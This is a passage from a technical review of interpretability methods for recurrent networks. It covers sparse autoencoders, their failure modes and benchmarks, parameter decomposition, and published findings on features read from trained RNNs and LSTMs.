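A result can be evidence for a higher level without meeting the levels below it. For example, adding $(0, 0.5)$ in the two-step example could change a network's behaviour, which would be evidence for level 5, even though that vector is not the direction of any feature. The swaps that Csordás and colleagues made in their wider GRUs also belong at level 5, because the networks then output the altered sequences.

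Named concepts can pass tests at levels 4 and 5 when the task is well understood. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and others built mean-difference directions for GPT-2 small, a transformer, using sentences that the model completes with one of two names. Reconstructing the state from these directions preserved the behaviour, removing them destroyed it, and editing a few reproduced the effect of a different sentence. Earlier work had established which attributes mattered to the task, an advantage few studies of a newly trained network will have.

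Level 6 requires a prediction that could fail. For example, if a direction holds the input from two steps ago in a network with a five-step delay, adding that direction to the hidden state now should raise the output three steps later and leave every other output unchanged. Checking this in a small recurrent network takes one extra run. A change at any other step means the claim about the direction is wrong or incomplete.

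## Recovering unnamed features from hidden states and weights

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already named and labelled. To find other features, researchers mostly use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns a large set of directions from unlabelled states and describes each state as a sum of a few of them. Newer methods split up the trained weights instead. Nearly all the evidence on both approaches comes from language models and synthetic data, so most claims about small recurrent networks rest on inference or hand calculation.

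### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. For a hidden state $h$, the encoder computes an activation $z_i$ for each of $n$ *latents*, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors $u_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the offsets to minimise the average of

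$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents. Templeton and colleagues include the length of $d_i$ in the second term because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The directions form the *dictionary*, which usually has many more entries than the state has dimensions.

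In the two-step network from the first section, two inputs of 1 produce the state $(1.5, 0.5)$. A dictionary that contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ rebuilds this state exactly with activations of 1 and 0.71. The encoder vectors $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1.41)$ compute these activations, as linear probes would. The penalty is $1.71\lambda$, and it makes activations slightly too small. If one latent accounts for a state of length $a$, the loss is lowest when its activation is $a - \lambda/2$.

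Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each state, and BatchTopK keeps $k$ per state on average over a batch. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the state from its first few latents alone, which tends to place common features in those latents.

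Training doesn't name the latents, so a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly, writes a description, and checks whether it predicts the latent's activity on other inputs. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether changing a latent's activation changed the model's behaviour as the description implied. In a recurrent network, the description has to cover the input history, as in "a tone three steps ago". Averaging the inputs that precede each activation would be a simple way to find such a label.

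### When the states determine the directions

The true feature directions are *identifiable* if a perfect method could recover them from the available data. Without sparsity they are not, because any invertible change of coordinates gives another set of directions and feature values that produces the same states.

Feature directions are easier to recover when features are sparse. If two features are seldom active together, most non-zero hidden states lie on two lines, one along each feature's direction. When there are more features and most states have two active, the lines are hard to see, but planes can also be used to find the directions. States with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, states with features 1 and 3 active lie in another, and the two planes intersect along the direction of feature 1. This works only if features occur in different combinations. If a light and a tone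 always occur together, only the sum of their directions can be recovered from the states.

The number of active features also has to be small compared with the width. If two different sets of at most $k$ active features produced the same state, subtracting one weighted sum of feature directions from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. This is impossible if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, which requires at least $2k$ units. A two-unit network therefore meets this condition only when one feature is active at a time.

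We can test these conditions by running the two-step network for longer. Its ReLU and weights turn one isolated input of 1 into the following states:

| Age of the input | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 0.25) |
| 4 | (0, 0.125) |

With isolated inputs of varying size, the states form three lines, and an SAE with three latents could find all three. Their labels would be "new input", "input one step ago" and "older input". The input has no single direction, because its direction depends on its age. On the third line, the state doesn't determine the input's age or size, since an input of 1 at age 3 and an input of 0.5 at age 2 both give $(0, 0.25)$.

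The SAE can decompose a state incorrectly when it holds two inputs. If a new input of 1 arrives two steps after another, the state is $(1, 0.5)$. The true description uses the first and third directions, with activations of 1 and 0.5, and has a penalty of $1.5\lambda$. The first two directions reconstruct the same state with activations of 0.5 and 0.71, for a penalty of $1.21\lambda$. The SAE's training objective therefore favours the false description, in which a new input of 0.5 arrives one step after an input of 1.

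The hidden state also isn't always the sum of the states each input would produce alone. If the second input arrives three steps after the first, the state is $(0.75, 0.25)$, but the sum is $(1, 0.25)$. The older input contributes $(-0.25, 0.25)$ when a new input is present and $(0, 0.25)$ when it is alone, because the ReLU acts on the total. An SAE models each feature as adding the same direction every time. Wider networks have more room to avoid the first problem, but a ReLU in the recurrence can cause the second at any width.

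### Ten thousand states from two hundred histories

Suppose a network with 100 units trains on 200 sequences of 50 steps. Recording every hidden state gives 10,000 states but only 200 independent histories, because the inputs determine all 50 states in a sequence and consecutive states share most of their contents.

The shortage is worst for combinations of inputs. If two inputs are each present at 1% of steps, the expected number of times the second arrives exactly three steps after the first in the whole dataset is $200 \times 47 \times 0.01^2 = 0.94$. About 39% of such combinations never occur, and most of the others occur in only one sequence, along with everything else that happened in it.

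*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) recommends 200 million samples to train an SAE with 4,096 latents on its synthetic data, or about 49,000 samples per latent. For an SAE of the same size, the small network provides 2.4 states per latent, and those states are not independent. The SAE would have about 820,000 parameters, nearly as many as the million numbers in the recorded states.

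A large enough dictionary can memorise the states. If all 10,000 states are different and have the same length, each can have its own latent, with both vectors pointing along that state and an offset that keeps the latent off for every other state. The reconstruction is then perfect, and each state activates one latent. Without an offset $b$, no perfect reconstruction can have a lower penalty, because the total penalty is at least $\lambda$ times the length of the state. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct every state perfectly, with the lowest penalty that allows this, and still contain only the training states.

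The dictionary has 4,096 latents, which is fewer than one per state but 20 per sequence, so it could contain data-point features even if the network has none. As with probes, testing for this requires held-out sequences, not just held-out states.

An experimenter who controls the inputs can run the trained network on millions of new sequences, even if it was trained on only 200. At about 12,000 multiplications per step, producing 200 million states takes 2.4 trillion multiplications, a modest amount of computation for a modern processor. The new sequences can also present the light without the tone. However, new sequences won't recover a distinction that the network never learned, and in the earlier example the two directions would still be only 10 degrees apart. This approach also doesn't help if the inputs are recordings that nobody can generate realistically.

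### Splitting, absorption and hedging

An SAE can also fail even with unlimited data, because its loss favors short descriptions whether or not they match the network's own features. In *feature splitting*, several latents divide up a single feature. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do this and still score well on common evaluations.

Splitting a feature into more latents can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose the dictionary has two directions of length 1, separated by an angle $\theta$. A state of length 1 halfway between them has a penalty of $\lambda/\cos(\theta/2)$, which a latent of its own would reduce to $\lambda$. The reduction is 29% at 90 degrees and 3% at 30 degrees. Extra latents therefore keep dividing a feature whose direction varies, such as a circle of months, but each further division lowers the penalty by less. In a recurrent network, an input also splits by age,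 the number of steps since it arrived. These divisions are real, but it may be hard to tell them from the artificial ones.

*Feature absorption* affects pairs of features where one implies the other. For example, a network might track whether a tone has sounded and, along a perpendicular direction, whether more than one has. With one latent per feature, each contributing 1 when present, a sequence with two tones has a penalty of $2\lambda$. Latents for "exactly one tone" and "two or more" reconstruct the same states perfectly, with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The "exactly one tone" latent can then look like it means "a tone has sounded", even though it is zero whenever there have been two. Someone who labelled it from its strongest examples would probably not notice.

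*Feature hedging* happens when a dictionary has too few latents and combines correlated features. Suppose that half of the non-empty states contain only feature 1 and half contain features 1 and 2, with perpendicular directions and equal strengths. The squared error of a single latent is lowest when it points 32 degrees from feature 1 towards feature 2. A larger dictionary avoids this but makes splitting more likely, so no size avoids all three problems.

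### Tests with known features

The best tests use synthetic states, because the experimenter knows the true directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features formed trees in which a feature could be active only if its parent was, and some were correlated. They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each and used F1 to measure how well the latents detected their matching features. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects.

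The best sparse autoencoder (SAE) design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes on the same states averaged 0.974. When features were more strongly correlated, the SAEs explained more of the variance but were slightly worse at detecting features, which is consistent with hedging.

Matching pursuit, which chooses one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the states best but recovered features poorly. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the encoder used accidental overlaps between directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features.

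Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger gap in a layer as wide as the 100-unit network. They placed 3,200 independent features along random directions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

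When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered only 3. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. TopK's success shows that the states contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they were designed or trained, not because the features were unidentifiable.

That is encouraging for anyone who can generate plenty of data from a small network. But if the network stores both rare and common inputs, the rare ones are likely to be missing from the dictionary even if they are present in the hidden state.

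### Two runs, two dictionaries

SAEs trained on the same network from different random seeds often learn different directions, though they should learn the same ones if they were finding the network's own features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features.

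Training ten SAEs from different random starts takes little compute in a small network, so it is easy to check whether they find the same latents. Agreement is only a minimum requirement, because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the random start, and all ten SAEs could easily learn the same wrong latents. Retraining the SAE also tests only the method, so checking whether the features themselves are stable requires retraining the network.

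### Directions that barely move

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well an SAE scores when it can hardly learn any directions. In their *soft-frozen* baseline, they gave each latent a random direction and kept it within 37 degrees of that direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) throughout training. In other baselines, they froze the directions or the encoder vectors entirely. They used the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. For Gemma, the smaller model, the SAE had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions.

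The scores below are for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma. Probe accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing measures how well an edit changes one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
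| Directions within a cosine of 0.8 of their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within a cosine of 0.95 of their start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen latents also predicted their activity almost as well, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given feature, so the soft-frozen SAEs must have reached these scores without finding the features' directions.

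This is a serious problem for the usual evaluations, but "near-equal" needs qualifying. A probe accuracy of 0.66 is 72% of the way from guessing to the fully trained score. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. On the other two layers tested, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so those ties show little about either kind of dictionary.

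The random baseline is even more important in narrow networks. In 10 dimensions, a random direction lies within 37 degrees of a given feature about 0.16% of the time, so a dictionary of 1,000 random directions has a 79% chance of containing a match for that feature by the same 0.8 criterion. An SAE of that size that recovered 79% of the features of a 10-unit network would do no better than chance. At 100 units, accidental matches almost never occur.

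### What the method is still good for

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Chanin's audit supports that reading. On synthetic data, probes on the latents of nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with equal probe scores can therefore differ in quality. On harder concepts that combined several features, probe scores tracked true quality well, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

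Other scores were misleading. One popular measure, which tests whether deleting latents removes a spurious correlation, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Measures like this may explain some of the apparent failures and successes of SAEs.

The case for SAEs is weak when labels for a concept already exist. Chanin cites a study by Kantamneni and others in which plain logistic regression beat probes on SAE latents, even when labelled data were scarce. SAEs are more useful for suggesting features that nobody thought to label. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for things as different as the Golden Gate Bridge and errors in code, and could steer the model by changing them. However, 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

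In a small recurrent network, it is sensible to treat each latent as a guess about a feature the hidden state represents. If a latent seems to represent "a tone three steps ago", an experimenter can test this by generating sequences with and without that tone, fitting an ordinary probe, and changing the state along the latent's proposed direction.

### Recurrent states in language models

No published study seems to have trained an SAE on the hidden states of a small recurrent network. The closest work concerns language models with recurrent layers. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies Gated DeltaNet layers, whose state is a matrix. Each token adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to that matrix, and later tokens read from it. Each of the SAE's latents is also a product of this form, so one latent can replace one of the model's own updates.

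Young replaced single updates in this way and compared the model's output with the original. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, replacing the update changed the output less than deleting it did. The replacement was still far from perfect, reducing the typical disturbance by 63% in one of the three layers tested and by less than 30% in the other two.

These layers come closer to having fixed directions than a simple recurrent network, in which $W_h$ generally turns every direction at every step. At each step, a gate shrinks the whole state, and the layer then changes only the part that lies along the current token's key, a vector that determines where the layer writes the token's information. An update that is nearly perpendicular to later keys therefore shrinks without changing direction. A formula based on this shrinkage predicted how small changes to the state would affect the output, with a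 typical $R^2$ of 0.98 for the eight latents Young tested.

The familiar problems remained: only 316 of 2,048 latents were active on held-out text, and less than 1% had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9 in a run with another seed. Both results come from a model with 800 million parameters, but neither suggests that recurrent states make dictionaries more stable.

### Splitting the weights instead

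An SAE describes the states a network visits but not how it gets from one to the next. *Parameter decomposition* looks for that in the weights, by writing them as a sum of components

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C ,$$

so that each input needs only a few of them. A component counts as unnecessary for an input if removing it leaves the output unchanged. The components should also be simple, which usually means that each is close to a *rank-one* matrix, one that reads along a single direction and writes along another.

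Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input. It keeps the components with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the output on their own. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found that this method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. In their alternative, a small learned function gives each component a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how necessary it is. Each component is then multiplied by a random number between its $g$ and 1. Training keeps the output unchanged under this random weakening while pushing every $g$ towards 0.

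Randomly weakening many components at once reveals when two of them do the same job. Removing components one by one would miss this, because the network still works without either one and fails only when both are missing.

The delay task offers a simple example of what this could find in a recurrent network. With three units, the network passes a value from the first to the second, then from the second to the third. The recurrent matrix is $W_h = A + B$, where $A$ moves the value from the first unit to the second and $B$ moves it from the second to the third. If only the first unit is active, multiplying $B$ by any number doesn't change the result, so that step needs only $A$.

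Rotating the hidden state by $Q$ changes the recurrent matrix to $QAQ^\top + QBQ^\top$, whose entries may all be non-zero. Every unit then looks polysemantic, but each part is still rank-one and each step still requires the same part as before. A successful decomposition would therefore recover the same two moves in any coordinates. It would also link an input's direction at one age to its direction at the next, a connection that researchers using an SAE have to find themselves.

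This also depends on sparsity. If all three units are always active, every step needs both parts, and nothing favours this way of splitting the matrix over many others. Because the network is recurrent, weakening $A$ at one step might change the output only two steps later, so the method would have to compare outputs over the rest of the sequence.

Small networks suit parameter decomposition mainly because it takes a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues' method recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than the older method did, but it could handle only slightly larger and more complex models. The recurrent matrix of a 100-unit network has 10,000 weights, and each rank-one component of it takes 200 numbers, so even 500 components would take only 100,000 numbers. No published work seems to have used either method on a recurrent network.

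### The compressed-computation dispute

Testing a decomposition method requires a network whose mechanism is known. One of the main test cases, the *compressed computation* model, turned out not to contain the expected mechanism. Braun and colleagues introduced it in 2025 alongside attribution-based decomposition. Its 50 ReLU units must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the outputs correctly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than such a network, which suggested that it shared its units among all 100 inputs.

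Bhagat and colleagues disputed this later in 2025. The model also had a *residual connection*, which carries the inputs around the 50 units and adds them to the output. Because the inputs lay along random directions that were only nearly perpendicular, this connection leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the leak in effect changed the target the network had to match, and that the network's advantage came from this change and disappeared without the residual connection.

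The experiment with 50 units and 100 features described earlier also left out the residual connection. Sharing appeared there once the loss used a power of the error above 2, because for the same total squared error, such a loss is lower when the error is spread over more outputs. For example, an error of $e$ on 50 outputs and an error of $e/\sqrt{2}$ on all 100 both give a total squared error of $50e^2$. With fourth powers, the totals are $50e^4$ and $25e^4$, so spreading the error halves the loss.

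In the network that shares its units, each input switches on its own group of five to seven units, and the output weights identify the input from that group. The original model therefore did not compute in superposition in the intended sense, but a similar model can learn to. The new version also gives decomposition methods a known mechanism to recover, although it is still feedforward. A natural recurrent counterpart would be the hand-built two-unit network that solves the 2-delay task with sharp forgetting, since its correct behaviour is known at every step.

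## What has been read from trained recurrent networks

Researchers have read concepts from trained recurrent networks with 48 to 4,096 units. A few of these concepts each had a dedicated unit, while others shared units with everything else the network stored. The best examples of dedicated units come from networks trained on very large amounts of text, so they are weak evidence about small networks trained on a few sequences.

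### A unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. Training made a single pass through 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes. The network was underparameterised, with about one weight per review. Its predictions could compress the text to 1.12 bits per byte, or roughly 43 billion bits in total. If each weight can store 5 bits, the network could have memorised about 1% of that.

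Radford and colleagues then ran the trained network on film reviews, recorded its final state and fitted a classifier to predict whether each review was positive or negative. A simple cut-off on one unit classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. They took this to mean that the unit holds almost all the information about sentiment that the network keeps. The two accuracies don't quite establish that, because other units could carry copies of the same information. Fitting a new classifier to the remaining 4,095 units would show whether they do.

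Holding the unit at its positive or negative extreme during text generation made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Some of the unfavourable ones still contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. These sample texts are decent evidence that the network uses the unit, but there is no count of how often the edit worked.

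The network's states were much less useful for concepts that matter little in product reviews. They did worse than older methods on a test of whether two picture captions have related meanings. Even for sentiment, accuracy on reviews of local businesses rose by just over one percentage point when the number of labelled examples increased by a factor of 10,000.

Why sentiment ended up on one unit is an open question. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates of an LSTM, which multiply each unit by its own number, encourage features to line up with units. For example, suppose a network has to keep $f_1$ and erase $f_2$. If each feature has its own unit, gate values of 1 and 0 are enough. If the units instead hold the rotated pair from the first section, $0.71(f_1 - f_2)$ and $0.71(f_1 + f_2)$, no pair of gate values works, because any gate that lets some of $f_1$ through also lets some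 of $f_2$ through. It therefore helps to store features on different units when the network must keep them for different lengths of time.

### Units for singular and plural

Grammatical number is an example of a concept that a network has to hold for a specific span, from the subject to the verb. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", it has to remember that "boys" is plural while it reads the singular noun "car". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM does this. The LSTM had two layers of 650 units, and other researchers had already trained it on Wikipedia text with no special training on grammar.

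They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the network still preferred the correct form of the verb. Two units in the second layer stood out:

| Subject and intervening noun | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, then singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| Singular, then plural | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |

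Guessing would give 50%. The gates of both units also behaved as expected of a memory for grammatical number. They admitted the subject's number, mostly blocked the later noun, and preserved the stored value until the verb. The weights from these units to the output had opposite effects on singular and plural verbs.

Removing any one unit made little difference when the subject was next to the verb or only an adverb or two away. The network evidently had another source of information about grammatical number, so Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder on all the other units at the moment the subject appeared and tested it on later words. The decoder worked for the next few words, but around the second noun its score (the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is reliably wrong) fell to about zero. In these test sentences the second noun always had the opposite number to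 the subject, so the other units had switched to encoding the number of the most recent noun.

The network therefore stored the same kind of information in two ways, on dedicated units over long distances and across many units over short ones. The removal test could only have found the dedicated units, because it misses any unit whose loss other units can compensate for. The effect of removal also depended on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 94% to 75%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect.

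Another unit tracked whether the main verb was still to come and had strong connections to the two number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes it as one of several units whose activity predicted syntactic properties of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings also held in networks with other random initialisations and training settings, so the dedicated units probably did not arise by chance from one initialisation.

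### Sequences stored by scale

The narrow GRUs that repeated sequences of symbols also had gates, but no separate direction for each position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate how such a network can work. The model adds the first symbol's vector to its state at full size, the second at 0.4 times that size, the third at 0.16 times, and so on. Even in an endless sequence, the later scales add up to only $0.4/(1-0.4) \approx 0.67$, so the first symbol dominates. The model then outputs that symbol, receives it back as its next input and subtracts its vector from the state. The second symbol's vector is now the largest, and the process repeats.

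A linear probe can't do this. Take a sequence of three symbols and look only at the direction for the symbol "B". Its value there is

$$1 \times [\text{first is B}] \;+\; 0.4 \times [\text{second is B}] \;+\; 0.16 \times [\text{third is B}].$$

The second symbol is B when this value is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56, and something else when it is 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16. No single cut-off separates the two groups, just as checking whether a three-digit number is large doesn't reveal its middle digit.

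The trained networks behaved in the same way. The table shows how accurately probes recovered the sequence from the final hidden state. Some networks received their previous outputs as input, and others produced the whole sequence without that feedback.

| Width | Linear probe, with feedback | Linear probe, no feedback | Probe that subtracts one symbol at a time, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
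| 48 | 1% | 31% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 89% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 98% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

At a width of 64, removing the feedback raised the linear probe's accuracy from 1% to 89%, although the width, the symbols and the training procedure were the same. Both kinds of network solved the task. Feedback makes it possible to remove one symbol at a time, and a network without it needs to keep the positions apart in some other way. (At 48 units the comparison is less fair, because the networks without feedback struggled with the task itself.)

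On the 64-unit networks with feedback, a more flexible, non-linear probe that predicted the whole sequence at once reached only 4%. A newly trained GRU decoder reached 98% with feedback and 25% without it. The decoder needed to use each symbol it had already read.

Networks of intermediate width used another arrangement, based on pairs of neighbouring symbols. At 256 units, swapping the contents of a subspace for one position between sequences worked only 18% of the time, but swapping subspaces for pairs worked 97% of the time. Pairs suit a network with feedback because it can use the symbol it has just produced to look up the next one. A linear probe could read individual symbols from these 256-unit networks with 89% accuracy, even though no one found a reliable way to change them individually. The probe alone would therefore not have revealed the entanglement.

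In the widest networks, gates closed sharply at different positions in the sequence, which froze some units after the first symbol, others after the second, and so on. Each position therefore had its own group of units. In the 64-unit networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol was stored at a smaller scale than the one before.

The edits based on scale also worked 94–95% of the time in the widest networks, whose positions had separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suspect this is because those networks also close their gates in order, so an edit with flexible scales can imitate the real pattern. Two incompatible descriptions of the same hidden state both passed a test by intervention, so an edit that produces the right output doesn't prove that the network uses the encoding the edit assumes.

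### Variables spread across every unit

Networks can also store values in separate directions that inspecting single units would not reveal. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained ungated networks of 64 and 128 tanh units on tasks that require remembering several vectors. In the simplest task, the network receives eight vectors of eight numbers, each $-1$ or $1$, and must then output the vectors in order repeatedly.

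They proposed that the network keeps each vector in its own slot, which may be any group of directions. With three slots holding one number each, the state after the last input is $(a, b, c)$. At the next step, the first value moves to the last slot and the others move forward one slot, giving $(b, c, a)$. The output weights always read the last slot, so the network outputs $a$, then $b$, then $c$, then $a$ again.

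We can test this idea without knowing where the slots are. With three slots, three rotations restore the original state, so the eigenvalues of $W_h$ should be the three cube roots of 1, which are 120 degrees apart in the complex plane. With eight slots of eight numbers, the eigenvalues should form eight groups of eight, 45 degrees apart. Rotating or stretching the coordinates of the hidden state doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the prediction holds even if every slot is spread across every unit.

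In the 128-unit networks without weight decay, the angles of the eigenvalues differed from the prediction by an average of at most 0.0055 radians (0.3 degrees) on all four tasks. These networks got at least 98% of their outputs right. The comparison covered 20 random starts, so the close match is good evidence that the networks consistently learn to move values between slots.

Matching eigenvalues show that suitable slots exist but don't give their directions. To find them, Karuvally and colleagues started from the directions that the output weights read, which must be the last slot, and followed them through the recurrence:

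$$\Psi_k = W_h^{\,s-k}\,\Psi_s ,$$

where $s$ is the number of slots and the columns of $\Psi_k$ are the directions of slot $k$. This is nearly the rule for the direction of an ageing input, $W_h^s W_x$, with the output directions as the starting point. It requires no labels, and no training beyond that of the network itself.

The hidden states showed no recognisable pattern when viewed unit by unit, but viewing them slot by slot revealed the stored vectors, which moved along at each step as predicted. The earlier workshop paper, *Episodic Memory Theory of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023), shows the same result for twelve vectors of five numbers.

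Karuvally and colleagues call this superposition, but it resembles the rotated pair more than the pentagon, because the slots have enough dimensions for every value. Their method had trouble when a network had too few dimensions. One network learned to repeat sixteen vectors of five binary values, 80 bits in total, although only 63 of its eigenvectors could hold information for long. It had apparently found a non-linear way to store them in 63 dimensions, and its states could no longer be read using the slots.

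The 64-unit networks sometimes had a similar problem on the eight-by-eight task, which needs exactly 64 dimensions. Without weight decay, they reached 97% accuracy with eigenvalues that did not fit the prediction. Small numerical errors could also spoil the calculated slots even when the eigenvalues matched. Karuvally and colleagues suggest that people could repair a network by editing its slots, but they did not test this, so the evidence that the slots control behaviour comes from the weights, not from interventions.

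### Objects in working memory

*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models of working memory* studied memory for pictures of objects. A pretrained image network processed each picture and passed the result to a recurrent network, which had 512 units in the versions without gates and 256 in the versions with them. The recurrent network had to decide whether the current object had the same location, category or identity as the one shown one, two or three steps earlier.

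Linear decoders could read whichever property the task required. Networks trained on a single property tended not to preserve the other two, while those trained on all three kept them all readable, with accuracies above 85%, even on trials where only one mattered. The architecture and pictures were the same throughout, so the training tasks determined which properties the decoders could read.

In networks without gates, a decoder trained during one task usually worked during another, but in GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates, it usually failed. This suggests that the gated networks stored the same property along different directions for different tasks, so a probe trained on labeled data from only one task might fail on the next. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gates, though, because the networks without them had twice as many units.

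The researchers had expected the recurrent networks to separate different values of a property more than the image network did. In most cases, the directions that distinguished the values were slightly less perpendicular than in the image network. This slight overlap evidently did not harm performance, and the researchers suggest that it makes the representation more compact.

Objects of different ages occupied different subspaces, much as single inputs did in the delay experiments. A decoder trained when an object first appeared worked poorly one or more steps later, but it worked on new objects at the moment they appeared, whatever their place in the sequence. The change from one step to the next looked like a rotation. A rotation fitted to one object also worked for other objects of the same age, but it failed at the next step. That failure may be partly a product of the method, since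 a few decoder directions determine only a small part of a rotation in a space of 256 or 512 dimensions.

Shifting the hidden state along a decoder's direction changed the network's responses, so at least some of the decodable properties also affected behaviour. Yang and colleagues (2019) had earlier found clusters of specialised units alongside units with mixed selectivity in networks trained on many cognitive tasks. Driscoll and colleagues later described patterns of activity over time that related tasks share. Because a single network can contain both specialised and mixed units, there may be no single answer to whether it separates its features.

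### Two angles on a torus

Unlike yes-or-no features, colours, directions and line orientations vary continuously around a circle, which raises the question of what shape the hidden states form. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained networks with 100 units to remember the orientations $\theta$ and $\varphi$ of two lines shown one after the other, and to report both after a delay.

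A line at 0 degrees looks the same as a line at 180 degrees, so each orientation traces out a circle. One way to store both is to use a separate plane for each:

$$(\cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 2\varphi,\ \sin 2\varphi).$$

The states then form a *Clifford torus*, a surface that needs four dimensions and has no curvature of its own. Changing one orientation leaves the coordinates of the other alone. The alternative is the surface of a doughnut, which needs only three dimensions. With doubled angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, its points are

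$$\big((2+\cos\beta)\cos\alpha,\ (2+\cos\beta)\sin\alpha,\ \sin\beta\big).$$

A linear reading of $\cos\alpha$ from the first coordinate now depends on $\beta$, which scales it by a factor of 1 to 3. The interference here multiplies the reading, so subtraction cannot remove it.

The trained networks used something close to the four-dimensional arrangement. Four directions accounted for 93% of the variation after both lines had appeared, and the planes for the two orientations were nearly perpendicular. The result held for other activation functions, noise levels and training algorithms. Cueva and colleagues suggest that this separation protects the memories from the noise they added to the units.

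Training strongly favored making these numbers readable, because the targets were the sine and cosine of the doubled angles and the output was linear. But this setup doesn't require the planes to be perpendicular, and the result was similar with another form of output.

The planes became somewhat less perpendicular when the network also had to report whether the second line was clockwise from the first. If the lines can take any orientation, the network must mix the two orientations in some way, for the same reason as in the exclusive-or problem. Orientations of $(0°, 45°)$ and $(90°, 135°)$ require one answer, while $(0°, 135°)$ and $(90°, 45°)$ require the other.

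Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, found a less tidy geometry in networks with a similar task. They measured how far the hidden state moves when an angle changes slightly,

$$G_{\theta\theta} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert^2 .$$

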